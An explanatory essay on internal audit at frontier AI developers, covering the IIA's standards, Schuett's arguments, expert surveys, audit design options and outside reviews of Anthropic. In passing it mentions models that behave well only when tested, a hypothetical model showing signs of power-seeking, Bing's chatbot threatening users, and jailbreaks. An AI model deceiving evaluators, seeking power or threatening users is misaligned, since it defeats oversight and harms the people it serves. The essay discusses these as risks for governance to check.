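# Internal audit at frontier AI developers: the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards and the case for adopting them

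## Internal audit and the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards

Internal audit is the part of an organisation that checks whether its risk management, controls and governance work, and reports its findings to the board of directors. Most listed companies have an internal audit team. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association founded in 1941, writes the profession's standards. It reports having more than 260,000 members (IIA, 2025).

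Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them. Whether they need such a team became a question in AI governance when Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that they do. (Schuett now publishes as Jonas Freund.)

Writers on AI often use "internal audit" for any audit that a company does in-house, such as engineers testing their own chatbot for racial bias. Schuett uses the term in its narrower corporate governance sense, to mean a standing function that examines how well the company manages its risks. This function is independent of senior management and answers to the board, usually through the audit committee, which also oversees the outside financial auditor.

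The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's current rules, apply equally to a function that a company staffs itself and to one that it contracts out, so a consultancy can serve as a company's internal audit function. A team that tests models and reports to the head of research cannot, even if its members are company employees.

The IIA defines internal auditing as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service". Assurance here means a statement that assesses governance, risk management or controls against stated criteria and gives its readers firmer grounds for confidence. An auditor who concludes that a control does not work also provides assurance, because the board then knows the state of that control.

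### The board's information problem

A board is legally responsible for overseeing a company's risks, but its non-executive members work for the company only part-time. They learn most of what they know about it from the executives they oversee, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the executives (the agents) do the work and know far more than the board (the principal).

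Suppose a developer has a safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it must have, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief risk officer tells the board that a new model falls below the level at which stricter safeguards apply. A part-time director has no way to check this, and a second risk executive would not solve the problem. The chief audit executive, as the profession calls the head of internal audit, tells the board how far to trust the risk officer's report, without offering a rival opinion on the model. For example, the chief audit executive might report whether the testers ran the tests that the framework calls for, or whether the people who interpreted the results also had a launch date to meet.

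This only helps if the auditors have their own access to the facts and to the board. Most of the IIA's requirements exist to protect that access.

### The Three Lines Model

The IIA divides up risk work using the Three Lines Model, formerly the Three Lines of Defense. The IIA (2020) dropped "of Defense" from the name because it sees decisions about risk as being as much about seizing opportunities as about defence. The model's origins are obscure. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, places them in the late 1990s or early 2000s and notes that the model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when bank regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it.

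The first line is the people who do the work and are responsible for its risks, which at an AI developer means the research and product teams. In Schuett's version, the lead of a research project is responsible for that project's risks, and responsibility extends up through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. If the project might produce a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, the first line is responsible for finding that out and acting on it.

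In the second line, a risk team and legal and compliance staff draft the procedures, supply expertise that the researchers in the first line lack, and challenge the researchers' risk management where it looks weak. Schuett was wary of placing a developer's technical safety team in this line, because safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A company that wants them in the role has to make this wider duty clear to them.

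Internal audit is the third line and checks the other two. Its auditors might review the company's testing policy for loopholes, or hire a red team (specialists who attack a model to expose its weaknesses) to see what the first two lines missed. They should also check whether the three-line arrangement is working. In 2022 the large technology companies already had internal audit teams, which often neglected the risks of AI to society, while research labs such as OpenAI usually had none. Schuett advised the technology companies to "bring AI to internal audit" and the research labs to "bring internal audit to AI".

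The three lines are roles, and the IIA lets a company combine the first and second in one team or even one person, but the third has to stay separate. Second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", in the IIA's words, whoever they report to, because their advice is part of how management decides. A safety team that reports directly to the board is therefore still second line. Internal auditors stay out of management's decisions and do not give assurance on anything they run or recently ran.

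The main criticism of the model comes from banking. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, argued that the lines are weaker in practice than in theory. Incentives push first-line staff to put profit ahead of caution. Second-line staff sit too close to the profit-seekers and often lack the skill to challenge them, and the quality of internal audit depends on the individuals who do it. They proposed a fourth line, made up of supervisory authorities and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. Other critics add that several layers of checkers can make people feel safe even though nobody feels responsible.

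Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but still defends the model as a whole, arguing that much depends on how a company sets it up and that extra lines would complicate it without necessarily improving it. That is a reasonable answer to the proposal for a fourth line, but a weaker one to the underlying complaint, because blaming every failure on implementation would make the model impossible to fault. Schuett also found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and the existing studies cover only internal audit. The complaint about skills probably applies more strongly to an AI developer than to a bank, since few people outside the research teams can judge whether a test of an AI model's abilities is any good. The model has the more modest benefit of forcing a company to write down who checks whom, and a company that has never done so is likely to find gaps.

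The IIA's diagram places outside checkers beside the three lines. They include financial auditors, regulators and, at an AI developer, the organisations that test its models before release. Combined assurance means coordinating these outside checkers with the internal ones. Without it, a board can receive three reports on one risk and none on another. One tool is an assurance map, a grid showing who checks each of the company's main risks. The IIA makes the chief audit executive responsible for the coordination (Standard 9.5). The chief audit executive may rely on other people's work, but must document why and is still responsible for the conclusions.

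### The Global Internal Audit Standards

The IIA issued its current standards on 9 January 2024, and they took effect a year later. They have five domains. The first is a short statement of purpose. The other four cover ethics and professionalism, the governance of the audit function, its management, and the conduct of individual audits, and together contain 15 principles and 52 numbered standards. Each standard separates requirements, which use "must", from preferred practices, which use "should" or "may".

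Independence begins with the mandate, which is the function's authority, role and responsibilities. The chief audit executive gives the board the information it needs to establish the mandate (Standard 6.1) and writes it into a charter (6.2), which the board approves. The IIA allows the charter to limit the scope of the work, and gives a focus on financial statements as an example. An AI developer could therefore have a board-approved charter and an active audit team that never examines how the company tests its models. However, the chief audit executive must periodically consider whether changed circumstances warrant discussing the mandate again, and the IIA lists a significant change in the organisation's risk profile among the possible reasons.

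Standard 7.1 covers the chief audit executive's reporting line, which runs directly to the board and usually to the chief executive for day-to-day administration. The board authorises the chief audit executive's appointment and removal, but on pay and performance reviews the IIA expects it only to give senior management its input. At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the audit function is independent and disclose any incident that may have compromised its independence. The IIA's examples include executives restricting access to records, pressing auditors to change a finding, or cutting the budget until the team can no longer fulfil its charter.

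The last of these explains why the board also approves the audit budget, along with the audit plan (6.3). The audit chief must seek that approval (10.1). Under Standard 6.3, the board is also expected to work with senior management to secure unrestricted access to data, records and staff, and to meet the audit chief periodically without executives present. The IIA recommends at least one such meeting a year and regards quarterly meetings as leading practice.

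Suppose internal auditors discover that a developer's testers skipped part of a required evaluation before a launch. Their final report must name the people who will deal with the problem and the date by which they should finish (15.1). The auditors must then confirm that management has acted (15.2) by asking about progress, reassessing the area as thoroughly as the seriousness of the finding warrants, and keeping a tracking record. If the date passes and little has happened, they obtain an explanation, and the audit chief decides whether the delay means senior management has accepted more risk than the company's stated tolerance allows.

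Under Standard 11.5, an audit chief who concludes that management has accepted more risk than the company tolerates must discuss the matter with senior management and, if they do not resolve it, take it to the board. Resolving the risk is expressly not the audit chief's responsibility, so the board can stop a launch but the audit chief cannot. The procedure also depends on the company having decided how much risk it will tolerate. Without that decision, the audit chief has no firm limit to hold management to.

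At least once every five years, a qualified outsider must assess the internal audit function (8.4) or validate its self-assessment, and at least one assessor must hold the IIA's Certified Internal Auditor qualification. The IIA expects the board to require the assessor to send it the full results directly. Two companies may not assess each other, but three or more peers may rotate assessments among themselves.

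Nearly all of these obligations fall on the auditors. The IIA lists the board's responsibilities, including its authority over the audit chief, as "essential conditions", but cannot force a board to meet them. When a board or senior management refuses a condition, the audit chief must explain how the refusal could affect the audit function. The two sides may agree on an alternative and document it. If they don't agree, the audit chief may conclude that the function cannot conform with the standards, and should record the reasons for the outside assessor.

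The IIA's standards are professional standards, and they legally bind a company only where a statute or a regulator's rule adopts them. A stock exchange can require its listed companies to keep an internal audit function without requiring them to follow the IIA's standards. If the law forbids auditors to meet part of the standards, Standard 4.1 requires them to meet the rest and disclose the gap, according to the text in the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) between the old standards and the new.

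### The IIA's AI Auditing Framework

None of the 52 standards is about auditing AI. The IIA has covered that subject in separate guidance, starting with a three-part series in 2017 and 2018. It organised its first AI Auditing Framework under AI strategy, governance and "the human factor", with seven elements for auditors to examine, including cyber resilience, AI competence, data quality, performance measurement and ethics. The auditor's task was to help an organisation understand how AI would affect its ability to create value. This focus suits a company adopting AI, but a company whose product might endanger people who have never dealt with it needs to ask a different question. Schuett found the passages on internal audit's own role rather short and somewhat out of date.

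*AI Is Here*, by the consultancy Weaver, dates a revised framework to 2023, and the IIA updated it again in September 2024. The IIA (2024) divides it into four parts: an overview of AI's history and uses; a guide to finding out how an organisation uses AI; the framework itself, which covers governance, management and internal audit and draws on the Three Lines Model; and a practitioner's guide with a glossary. It also refers auditors to the AI risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The revision is closer to the rest of the IIA's thinking than the original was, but it still starts from an organisation that uses AI. An auditor at a frontier developer could use much of the governance material, but the outline has no heading for matters specific to these companies, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or the decision to release a model.

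The IIA has a stronger instrument in its Topical Requirements, which auditors must follow whenever an audit covers the topic in question. The first four that the IIA announced, in January 2025, concern cybersecurity, third-party risk, culture and business resiliency. The cybersecurity requirement would be relevant to an audit of how a developer protects its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. None of the four covers whether a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities are sound. The IIA defines a finding as a gap between criteria and what the auditors observe, so auditors need criteria before they can make findings. To audit those tests, they would have to take their criteria from elsewhere, and the most readily available source is the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself.

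## The case made in 2023 and 2024, and its limits

In a December 2022 paper, Schuett applied the Three Lines Model to AI companies and gave three ways it might reduce harm. Dividing up the risk work would expose risks that nobody was managing, internal auditors would find practices that looked good on paper but failed in use, and the board would get information that had not come from the executives. Two of these depend mainly on the third line, internal audit, so a paper about internal audit alone was a natural next step.

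Schuett (2023) argued for internal audit at companies whose stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The preprint, *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, appeared in May 2023. Schuett published the revised version, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in October 2024.

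In the revision, Schuett changed the title and defined the companies by the models they build, whether or not they say they are building AGI. The new version added an account of problems specific to frontier AI, such as dangerous capabilities that appear without warning, and a comparison with audits of IT systems. It dropped a blueprint for setting up the team. Later work, such as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), took up the practical questions.

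The lists of benefits and limits changed too. In 2023 Schuett named four benefits: better risk management, a better-informed board, a signal of responsibility, and a contact for whistleblowers. In 2024 the signal of responsibility moved from the list to the conclusion. The 2023 limits were friction, limited evidence, dependence on individuals, cost, and the fact that internal audit is not a complete solution. The 2024 list kept only friction and dependence on individuals, and added capture by senior management.

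Most of this tightened the case, but the handling of the evidence got worse. In the preprint, Schuett cited studies linking internal audit to stronger controls and lower perceived risk. Schuett conceded that these findings do not match the benefits claimed for AI developers and might not apply to them, which left the benefits "somewhat speculative". In 2024 Schuett cited much the same studies as evidence of internal audit's value and left out the warning, though the conclusion calls for research once a developer has an internal audit function to study.

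The preprint's reply to the objection about cost was also weak. Schuett expected the benefits to outweigh the costs in most cases because there are cheap versions of internal audit, such as asking one or two employees to do the work part-time. But Schuett also said in the preprint that internal auditors should have no other roles.

### The 2023 expert survey

The preprint's evidence of expert support came from a survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, academia and civil society, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement on internal audit used the term in its corporate governance sense. Forty-four respondents agreed with it, 26 of them strongly,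 and three disagreed.

Internal audit had 86% support, close to the 85% average for all statements on the list. It ranked 36th out of 50 by mean score, with 1.29, compared with 1.80 for having outsiders audit powerful models before deployment.

Respondents from AI companies gave internal audit a lower score (1.12) than academics did (1.73), although they supported the listed measures more strongly overall. The groups are small and the difference on this item is not statistically significant, so it is at most a hint that people who would be audited like the idea less. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew when choosing experts, and they suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement throughout. The survey did not require respondents to say how much delay or expense they would accept. Few experts opposed internal audit, but they supported many other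 measures more strongly.

### Finding practices that do not work

Schuett's main example of what auditors might find is a flaw in model evaluations, the tests that show whether a model can do something dangerous. A developer may never test for some capability. Auditors could examine how the company decides which tests to run, and use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to learn what other developers test for. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in the world, so Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later results from early ones, which would help decision-makers judge how far to trust the tests.

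The people who build a model often also evaluate it. They want to release it, and may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff interpret the results, and could challenge conclusions that look biased. Most evaluations also record what a model does without explaining why, so a model that behaves well only when tested would pass. In 2024 Schuett still treated this kind of deception as a future problem. Auditors with enough technical skill could test models for it themselves, perhaps as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does.

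Some of these tasks suit an auditor better than others. Checking how a company chooses its tests, and who interprets the results, is ordinary audit work on a new subject. Predicting evaluation results and probing models for deception are closer to research, and under the IIA's rules a team that ran such tests for the company could not give assurance on them. A developer would probably do better to give that work to the second line and have the auditors check it.

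The case is stronger for security. Schuett cites a 2024 RAND report suggesting that frontier developers could not defend themselves against the most advanced attackers. Internal audit could commission a red team to look for weaknesses and monitor whether the company follows published security standards. Auditors already do this kind of work at other companies.

Auditors could also examine safety frameworks. The frameworks Schuett examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all contained commitments to pause development and deployment if the company's safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. They might meet every formal requirement of the framework and still defeat its purpose. An auditor who read only the paperwork could easily miss this,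 so Schuett wants auditors to attend meetings and interview staff as well.

If companies already take the most care where the stakes are highest, auditors would find only minor faults. Schuett granted in 2022 that this might be true in obvious cases, since companies often assess new state-of-the-art models at length before release. It is less likely to be true of a procedure that looks thorough but fails when somebody makes a mistake or tries to evade it.

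### A better-informed board

By 2024 the board's information problem had become more pressing because developers had given their boards more to decide. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the board to overrule senior management on certain decisions. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Schuett uses OpenAI as a cautionary example. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Board members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them and even lied. After criticism inside the company and a public outcry, Altman returned and several of those directors left. Schuett warns against relying too heavily on these reports and says it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed. The case supports the modest conclusion that an information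 gap between directors and executives can have very large consequences.

The episode also exposes a weakness in the argument, which is that better information from internal audit does not give a board the authority to act on it. In the preprint, Schuett argued that the board's information matters partly because the board can influence management, including by replacing the chief executive. OpenAI's directors used that power but could not enforce their decision. Evidence from an independent auditor might have helped them explain the decision, but it would not necessarily have persuaded the staff.

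### A contact point for whistleblowers

Suppose an engineer is convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Going public might spread dangerous information. In Schuett's proposal, the engineer could instead take the evidence to internal audit, which the research lead does not control. The auditors could report the case to the board, which could raise it with management before the release. The auditors could also advise the engineer on other steps.

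Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit. The role also creates a problem under the IIA's standards, because auditors who run a reporting channel cannot give the board assurance that the channel works.

California has since approached the problem differently with SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Through it, they can report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any who are accused in a report.

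SB 53 provides the route to the board that Schuett wanted, but it does not require an independent team such as internal audit to run this channel. A developer could leave it to the legal department, for instance.

### Delay, pressure and scarce skills

Internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks it plausible that internal auditors would have found flaws in some of the risk assessment methods. If the flaws were serious, the auditors would presumably have reported them to the board. The board might then have opened an investigation and had the company improve its methods and repeat the assessment, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months.

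Schuett replies that such a delay would benefit society and might also benefit the company. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, or 9%, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Microsoft drew bad press when Bing's chatbot gave bizarre answers and threatened users.

These examples prove less than they seem to. Schuett himself notes in the preprint that Alphabet and Microsoft both appeared to have internal audit teams already. Having a team did not prevent either embarrassment, perhaps because the auditors' work did not cover decisions about AI products. Embarrassment also harms the company itself. When the harm would fall on strangers, a delay could be good for society but bad for the developer, so the appeal to the company's own interest fails.

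The objection that management can capture internal auditors is harder to answer. In 2022 Schuett wrote that auditors tend to side with management because of how particular companies set up the function. By 2024 Schuett described staying independent as a continuing challenge for every internal audit function, because executives find informal ways to influence it.

Surveys of auditors support the gloomier view. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America for a 2015 study. More than half said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and 49% said they had been told to keep out of high-risk areas.

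Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* analysed the worldwide 2015 survey that also measured use of the Three Lines Model. In this larger group, 23% said they had been directed to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer, according to the finance publication CFO. The figure may be lower because only about a quarter of these respondents were heads of internal audit, whom executives are more likely to approach. Rittenberg says auditors who resist sometimes face pay cuts, unwanted transfers or dismissal.

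Both surveys rely on auditors' own accounts, and neither figure shows how many gave in. The instruction to stay out of high-risk areas should worry an AI developer most. If executives steer auditors away from tests for dangerous capabilities, there will be no findings about those capabilities to suppress. Schuett proposes adding outsiders, such as external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards. That is sensible, but it also means a board should not rely on internal audit as its only independent source of information.

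Finally, the benefits depend on people who are able and willing to find fault, and few candidates know both auditing and AI. Schuett also considered how a frontier developer would fare on six factors that Merhout and Havelka had identified in 2008 as critical to good IT audits. Auditors need a method, but none existed for frontier AI, and a new one might soon be outdated. They need time, but the company is in a hurry to release. They also need support from senior management, including the executives whose work they examine, and those executives may see no need for an audit function.

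Schuett proposes training auditors in AI, training AI governance experts in auditing, and using AI tools to help both groups. These steps address the shortage of people better than the shortage of methods. Without agreed criteria, auditors can show that a company broke its own rules, but not whether the rules were good enough.

### Legitimacy without substance

In 2022 Schuett doubted that adopting the Three Lines Model would change many people's opinion of a company, since most have never heard of the model. But in 2023 Schuett listed signaling responsibility as one of four benefits of internal audit. The first lab with an audit team would get most of the good publicity, and its executives might find it easier to show that they had met their legal duty of care.

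In 2024 Schuett still presented good publicity as a benefit of internal audit, but added a warning in a footnote. Critics of external audit worry that an organisation's legitimacy depends more on being seen to have an audit than on the audit's substance. Schuett grants that the same might apply to internal audit.

The warning deserved more than a footnote, because internal auditors report to the board, and outsiders may learn that a developer has an internal audit function without learning what the auditors have found or whether executives have captured them. A developer whose auditors examine only its accounts could truthfully say that it has an internal audit function.

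In the preprint, Schuett played down the danger of a false sense of security because he doubted that people at labs would rely too much on the audit team. That may be true of researchers, but directors and investors are further from the work. A director who hears nothing from the auditors about AI and assumes they found no problems is worse off than one who knows that nobody has checked.

### Evidence from other industries

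Schuett found no studies of internal audit's effectiveness in an AI setting, so the evidence comes from other industries. *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing the main claim. It compared business units that had undergone an internal audit with matched units of the same company that had not, so a change that affected the whole company equally, such as a new chief executive, cannot explain a difference between them. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk and a greater improvement in performance than managers of the other units.

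The sample was small, which Schuett describes as 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany. The study also measured risk by asking the heads of the units, who may feel safer after an audit even if nothing has changed.

Other studies compare stronger internal audit functions with weaker ones, so they provide less evidence on whether having one helps at all. Oussii and Taktak (2018), in *The impact of internal audit function characteristics on internal control quality*, surveyed 59 chief audit executives at listed companies in Tunisia. Their regression linked better internal controls to more competent auditors, more quality assurance of the audit work, follow-up of findings, and an audit committee that reviews the audit programme and its results.

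In *The Role of the Internal Audit Function in the Disclosure of Material Weaknesses*, Lin, Pizzini and colleagues (2011) used data from 214 firms that report under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting. Firms with better-educated internal auditors disclosed fewer material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in the controls over financial reporting. These firms may have had fewer flaws, or they may have found fewer.

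These findings are correlations. A well-run company may have both good auditors and good controls without one causing the other. Causation can also run in the opposite direction. *Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality*, a study based on LinkedIn data, associates more competent internal auditors with fewer misstatements and material weaknesses, but also finds that firms invest in their auditors' competence after such failures. Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, partly addressed the problem by controlling for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor, and still found that management misconduct was less likely where internal audit was better.

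Schuett says results like these might not carry over to AI, because AI developers' focus on research makes their structure different from that of other companies, and because the risks from AI are broader than those from other products. Measurement is probably just as big an obstacle. Accounting rules define correct accounts, and researchers can count how often companies have to correct theirs. Nobody has a comparable standard for a test of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. The disasters that such tests are meant to prevent are also rare, so a good audit function and a bad one could have the same clean record for years.

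The results most likely to carry over to AI developers concern how a company treats its auditors' work. Whatever the subject of the audit, it should help if the audit committee reads the reports and the auditors later check whether management has fixed the problem.

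## How the function would work: designs from 2023 to 2026

### The 2023 blueprint

In a part of the 2023 preprint that the 2024 version left out, Schuett described how a developer could set up an internal audit function. The company would write a charter, appoint a chief audit executive, hire a small team and arrange regular reviews of the team's own work.

The charter would cover all of the company's risk management, though the auditors would concentrate on the most severe risks. It would also state their right to read documents, attend meetings and question staff, because an auditor will eventually want to see an unreleased model or sit in on a sensitive discussion between senior researchers. The auditors would report any refusal to the board.

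Schuett suggested starting with the chief audit executive and two full-time auditors, then growing to between three and five auditors over two years. For the chief audit executive, audit experience and a willingness to have difficult conversations with executives matter more than deep knowledge of AI. Schuett doubted that any candidate would have all the desired qualities and offered no solution. Auditors from other industries are used to worrying about lawsuits and bad press, and might not appreciate how much is at stake.

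The team would work in engagements of two to four weeks, each with at least two auditors. An engagement might have a narrow question, such as whether a process complies with a particular law, or an open one, such as how many flaws the auditors can find in the risk assessment before a launch. The auditors would learn how staff are supposed to do the work and then how they actually do it. They might repeat a risk calculation themselves, or ask an engineer to break a policy and see whether anybody notices. Their report, which can be an email, should mention good practices and unnecessary ones as well as faults.

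These engagements look short. Two auditors working for four weeks spend about 40 working days on an audit, while a sample audit plan in a later design study allows 80 to 100. At that rate, Schuett's two auditors would complete four or five audits a year, so they would have to choose their subjects carefully.

### Four design choices

Francesca Gomez and four colleagues at Arcadia Impact in London published that later study, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, in December 2025. They wrote it partly to help companies follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It compares options for what to audit, who should do it, how often, and with what access to information. The analysis is based on audit standards and experience in other industries rather than a field trial, and the ratings are the authors' judgements.

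Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels and compare the levels by cost, by how much an audit would disrupt the company's releases, and by how quickly its findings would go out of date.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast assurance decays | Cost | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities; safety filters | Fast | High | High |
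| System | Access controls, monitoring, security of model weights, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Release decisions, board oversight, escalation of problems | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | The whole chain from model to board | Slowly | High | Medium |

Model-level audits examine the source of the danger directly, but a new jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) can make their findings obsolete, and these audits do nothing to stop a thief copying the model's weights. A system-level audit can show whether the company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss what is happening in the company's technical systems. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but had left known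 vulnerabilities unpatched.

A small internal audit team should probably start with systems and governance. Outside organisations already test models for the leading developers, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills needed for system-level work. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any existing assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

A company can employ all its internal auditors, outsource the work to another firm, or keep its own chief audit executive and bring in specialists. An in-house team knows the company well and works inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt its independence. Safety researchers who join the team need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, unless it also hopes to sell the company consulting. However,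 the company has to share more secrets with an outside firm than under the other two arrangements. The British bank Monzo first outsourced all its internal audit work but had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement because outsiders can provide scarce skills while the most sensitive evidence stays with employees, or even with the chief audit executive alone. It requires more coordination, since the company must decide who owns each finding and who follows it up. Their example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect all the sensitive evidence. But METR was writing as an external reviewer, so the example shows a way to handle secrets without testing the whole arrangement.

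A company must decide how often to update its audit plan and how often to audit each item on it. Updating the plan takes little beyond the chief audit executive's time. The IIA requires a fresh risk assessment at least once a year and recommends reviewing it quarterly. Risks can change within a few months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that humans were still directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

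Each audit takes weeks of staff time, so frequent audits are expensive. The study uses annual audits as the baseline and considers them best suited to governance and stable systems. After a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capabilities, auditors might return every quarter or half-year. They could also carry out an unscheduled review in six to eight weeks, though it would give only limited assurance. Continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time, suits system-level controls such as access logs, but it is costly to build, and somebody has to check the software.

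*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous material. A gap that long can fit entirely between two annual audits, so the frequency of checks matters. A daily automated check might have caught it, depending on what had gone wrong.

Access to information is the hardest of the four choices, because evidence that would make an audit more convincing could also do great harm if it leaked. Organisation charts and policies are fairly safe to share but show only what the company intends. Procedures and system documents show how it designed its controls, which could help an attacker. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn whether staff follow the procedures. Audits of Boeing's 737 MAX production found that staff systematically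 failed to follow written procedures. Technical evidence, such as logs, test results and model weights, is the most dangerous to expose, but auditors cannot give meaningful assurance about a model without some of it.

Gomez and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Under tiered access, fewer people see the more sensitive material. A clean room lets auditors inspect material in a controlled environment without taking it away. A company can also limit how long auditors have access and how much they see. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models. If auditors still cannot see what they need, they should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

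### A worked example

The following audit is hypothetical. A developer's risk register includes misuse of unreleased models by its own staff, a risk that nobody has audited. The chief audit executive adds it to the annual plan, which the board approves. At the time of the audit, 400 accounts can reach the company's newest unreleased model. Company policy requires the security lead to approve each account in writing before it goes live.

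Two auditors choose 40 of the 400 accounts at random, ask for the approvals, and find that 6 accounts, or 15% of the sample, have none. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 30%, or between 24 and 120 of all the accounts. Because the policy allows no exceptions, even the low end of that range is enough to conclude that the control is failing, so the auditors don't need a larger sample.

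The auditors then look for the cause. All six accounts belong to engineers who joined a project group, and the access software automatically lets everyone in that group use the model, so reminding staff of the policy would not fix the problem. The auditors also check the logs and find no sign that the six engineers misused the model, but this finding does not cover accounts outside the sample.

The report to the board rates the problem as high risk and sets out the rule, the finding, the cause and the agreed fix. The head of security will suspend the six accounts immediately and, within two weeks, check the other 360 that the auditors did not sample. By 30 June, they will also change the software so that no account can reach the model without a recorded approval.

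In July the auditors return and compare the complete list of accounts with the complete list of approvals. They don't rely on a second sample of 40, because it could easily show no faults even if the problem still affected 5% of accounts. They also try to open an account without approval. The software blocks the attempt, and they close the finding.

Suppose the head of research had blocked the change because it would slow work before a launch. The chief audit executive would raise the matter with senior management and then, if necessary, with the board, as the IIA's standards require. The board could order the change or knowingly accept the risk. The auditors could not shut down the accounts themselves. If the board sided with management, the finding would probably stay inside the company, because the chief audit executive needs permission to share reports with outsiders.

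### Whether outside auditors could do the job instead

Schuett argued in 2023 that outside auditors should complement internal audit, not replace it. Outside auditors may be able to tell the public what they find, but they usually see a company at a single point in time, and developers may be reluctant to show them sensitive research. Internal auditors work at the company all year and learn its habits as well as its documents.

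*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed outside audits that would overcome much of this disadvantage. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would judge its practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. Their findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held, and automated monitoring would cover the time between deeper reviews. Schuett, now publishing as Freund, is a co-author, though the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in it.

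The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider its risks more broadly. At AAL-3 they would rely on those statements even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so outside audits still depend partly on the company's honesty.

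METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much access an outsider can already get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including data on computing power and staff numbers. Schuett suggested starting an internal audit function with a team of about the same size.

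METR used this access to review what Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said about AI speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

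The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording conveyed more confidence than Anthropic's own analysis supported. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

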